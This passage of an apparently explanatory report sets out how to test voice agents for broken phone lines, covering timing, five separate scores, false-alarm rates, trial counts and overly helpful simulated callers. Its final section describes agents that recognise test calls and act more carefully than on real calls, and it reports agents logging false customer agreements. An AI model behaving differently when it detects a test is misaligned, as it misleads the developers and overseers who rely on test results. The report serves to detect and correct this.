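Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, show how to control the timing. Their software played 47 recorded lines to three voice agents that negotiate freight prices. It sent each 20-millisecond frame at a time calculated from the start of the call, so that small delays could not add up. They first checked the software on a simulated agent with a known delay. They also timed the agents' replies at the caller's end, because two common toolkits,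 Pipecat and LiveKit, understated the caller's wait by 9 and 22 percent in their own reports. Tests of broken channels need to measure detection delay at the caller's end for the same reason.

The test would give five scores.

| Score | How the tester calculates it |
|---|---|
| Detection | The share of broken calls in which the agent reports a fault or acts on it, and the share of working calls in which it does so wrongly |
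| Delay | The time from the start of the fault to the first sign that the agent has detected it |
| Diagnosis | Whether the agent identifies the kind of fault and its direction, or admits that it can't tell when the evidence fits several |
| Response | Whether the order system ends in the right state and the caller knows what happened |
| Honesty of the log | The share of statements in the agent's record that match what each side sent and received |

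As in AgentAbstain, a test should credit an agent with detecting a broken channel only if the agent handles both calls in a pair correctly. An agent that asks "Are you still there?" in every call would then get no credit.

Average detection delay can mislead because it leaves out the faults that the agent never detects. Suppose one agent detects a fifth of faults in two seconds and misses the rest, while another detects them all in six seconds. The first has the shorter average delay but is much worse. A better measure would be the share of all faults detected within 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

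The log needs its own score because an agent can say sensible things on a call and still record something false. In some of the tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues, the simulated carrier said "ok" while the agent was talking, as people do to show they are listening. The agent registered an agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls. These are small numbers, but a shop that read only the log would have no reason to doubt the deal. The tester can catch this by comparing every "customer confirmed" entry with the recording from the customer's end.

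The five scores should be reported separately rather than averaged. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark of speech under real-world conditions, argues for describing voice systems by a profile of separate abilities. A shop might accept an agent that is slow to detect a dead line but not one that invents a customer's consent, and a single score could make it impossible to tell them apart.

### From test scores to real calls

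Half the calls in such a test are broken, but very few real calls are, so a detector will look far more reliable in the test than in ordinary use.

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of broken calls and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of working ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If 2 percent of calls in actual use are broken, then out of 10,000 calls the detector catches 190 of the 200 broken ones but raises 490 false alarms on the 9,800 working ones. Only about 28 percent of its 680 alarms are correct.

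Riley reports that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day for Starlink, the satellite internet company. At these invented rates, a service of that size would raise 980 false alarms a day and miss 20 broken calls. For half the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 1.9 percent without missing more broken calls. For 90 percent to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.2 percent.

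Whether 28 percent precision is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. False alarms do almost no harm if the harness only checks a packet count, but if the agent hangs up and calls back, it will annoy 490 customers to help 190.

The developer also needs enough trials to support a claim that failures are rare. Suppose an agent handles 300 broken calls without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of a perfect run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The result therefore supports, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a true rate below about 1 percent. The rate may still not be zero, and with 400 broken calls a day, a rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly four failures a day.

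Statisticians use a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. The number of trials needed grows quickly. If the 300 trials cover six kinds of fault equally, each kind gets only 50, and the limit for each is about 6 percent. To support a false alarm rate below 0.2 percent, the developer would need 1,500 working calls without a false alarm.

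The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 scripts ten times each produces 300 calls, but if an agent either always or never fails on a given script, the developer has learned about only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10 percent. Developers therefore learn more from new scripts than from repeats, though some repeats are necessary because agents behave inconsistently.

Raters in the study by Singh and colleagues needed about 24 to 36 minutes per case, so human review of 300 calls would take about 120 to 180 hours. Much of that review is unnecessary when the tester injects the faults, because software can check the order system, the timing and most of the log against what the tester sent. People can then concentrate on whether the agent's explanation would have made sense to the caller.

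### Simulated callers who are too helpful

A simulated caller can make an agent look better at repair than it is. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than real users and has a perfect memory. It is instructed to offer to spell its name if the agent asks for a repeat. If the agent goes quiet, the caller asks something like "Are you still there?" and hangs up only after two such attempts fail. By asking, it alerts the agent to the problem, whereas a real caller might wait in silence or hang up at once.

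A simulated caller's patience matters because repair takes several turns. Suppose an agent needs three extra questions to recover an order number, and a fifth of the remaining callers hang up at each one. A test with a simulated caller who never hangs up would record a success every time, but only 51 percent of real callers would still be on the line.

A caller with a perfect memory also has little reason to go quiet while looking for an order number, so τ-Voice contains few of the long, harmless silences that an agent most needs to tell apart from a dead line. Testers have to add these silences themselves, ideally with lengths measured from real calls. Sierra's software lets testers adjust the caller's patience and tolerance for silence, so they can run the same faults with several kinds of caller.

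Simulated callers also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12.0 percent of trials in one check, nearly always because the caller had not followed its instructions. Rerunning these trials is sensible, but it could bias a test of broken channels. If a simulated caller is more likely to go wrong when the agent falls silent or talks nonsense, discarding those calls will remove some of the agent's worst failures from the results. The tester should report the number of reruns separately for the broken and working groups.

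Recordings of real people avoid some of these problems, since they stay on script and the accents are genuine. But they only cover questions the testers expected. Popoca Moran and colleagues gave their software a choice of recordings in only 6 of 40 turns. If an agent asks, "Did you say anything before 'cancel it'?", the recordings have to include an answer, or the agent gets no benefit from asking the right question. A good compromise would be to run large numbers of tests with simulated callers, then have people phone the agent over deliberately damaged lines.

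### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can distinguish test calls from real ones. Synthetic voices, repeated customer names or faults that always begin in the third turn can reveal a test. A model that detects these signs could check every order number twice in tests but guess on real calls. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a model trained on similar test calls may learn that callers with these voices tend to have bad lines.

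Public benchmarks are the easiest to train on. Sierra has published τ-Voice's tasks and software, but keeps the official caller voices private and lets developers generate similar ones. This makes it harder to train an agent on the exact voices, but not on the tasks.

Pairing each broken call with a matched working one only partly corrects for models that behave differently in tests. A model that becomes suspicious of every test call will raise more false alarms on the working calls, which will lower its score. But a model that is just more careful in tests will do well on both calls in a pair, so its score will overstate how well it does in ordinary use.

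To check for this, the tester can keep the same faults but change the signs, using new voices, names and timing. If the agent's scores fall, it was probably relying on those signs. A stronger check is to have staff phone the live service as ordinary customers and deliberately drop part of what they say, using dummy orders so that no real customer is affected. The developer can also search the records of real calls for long gaps the harness detected in the caller's speech, and see how often the agent asked about them. If it asks about 90 percent of such gaps in the test but only 40 percent on real calls, the test result doesn't carry over, whether or not the model recognised the test.
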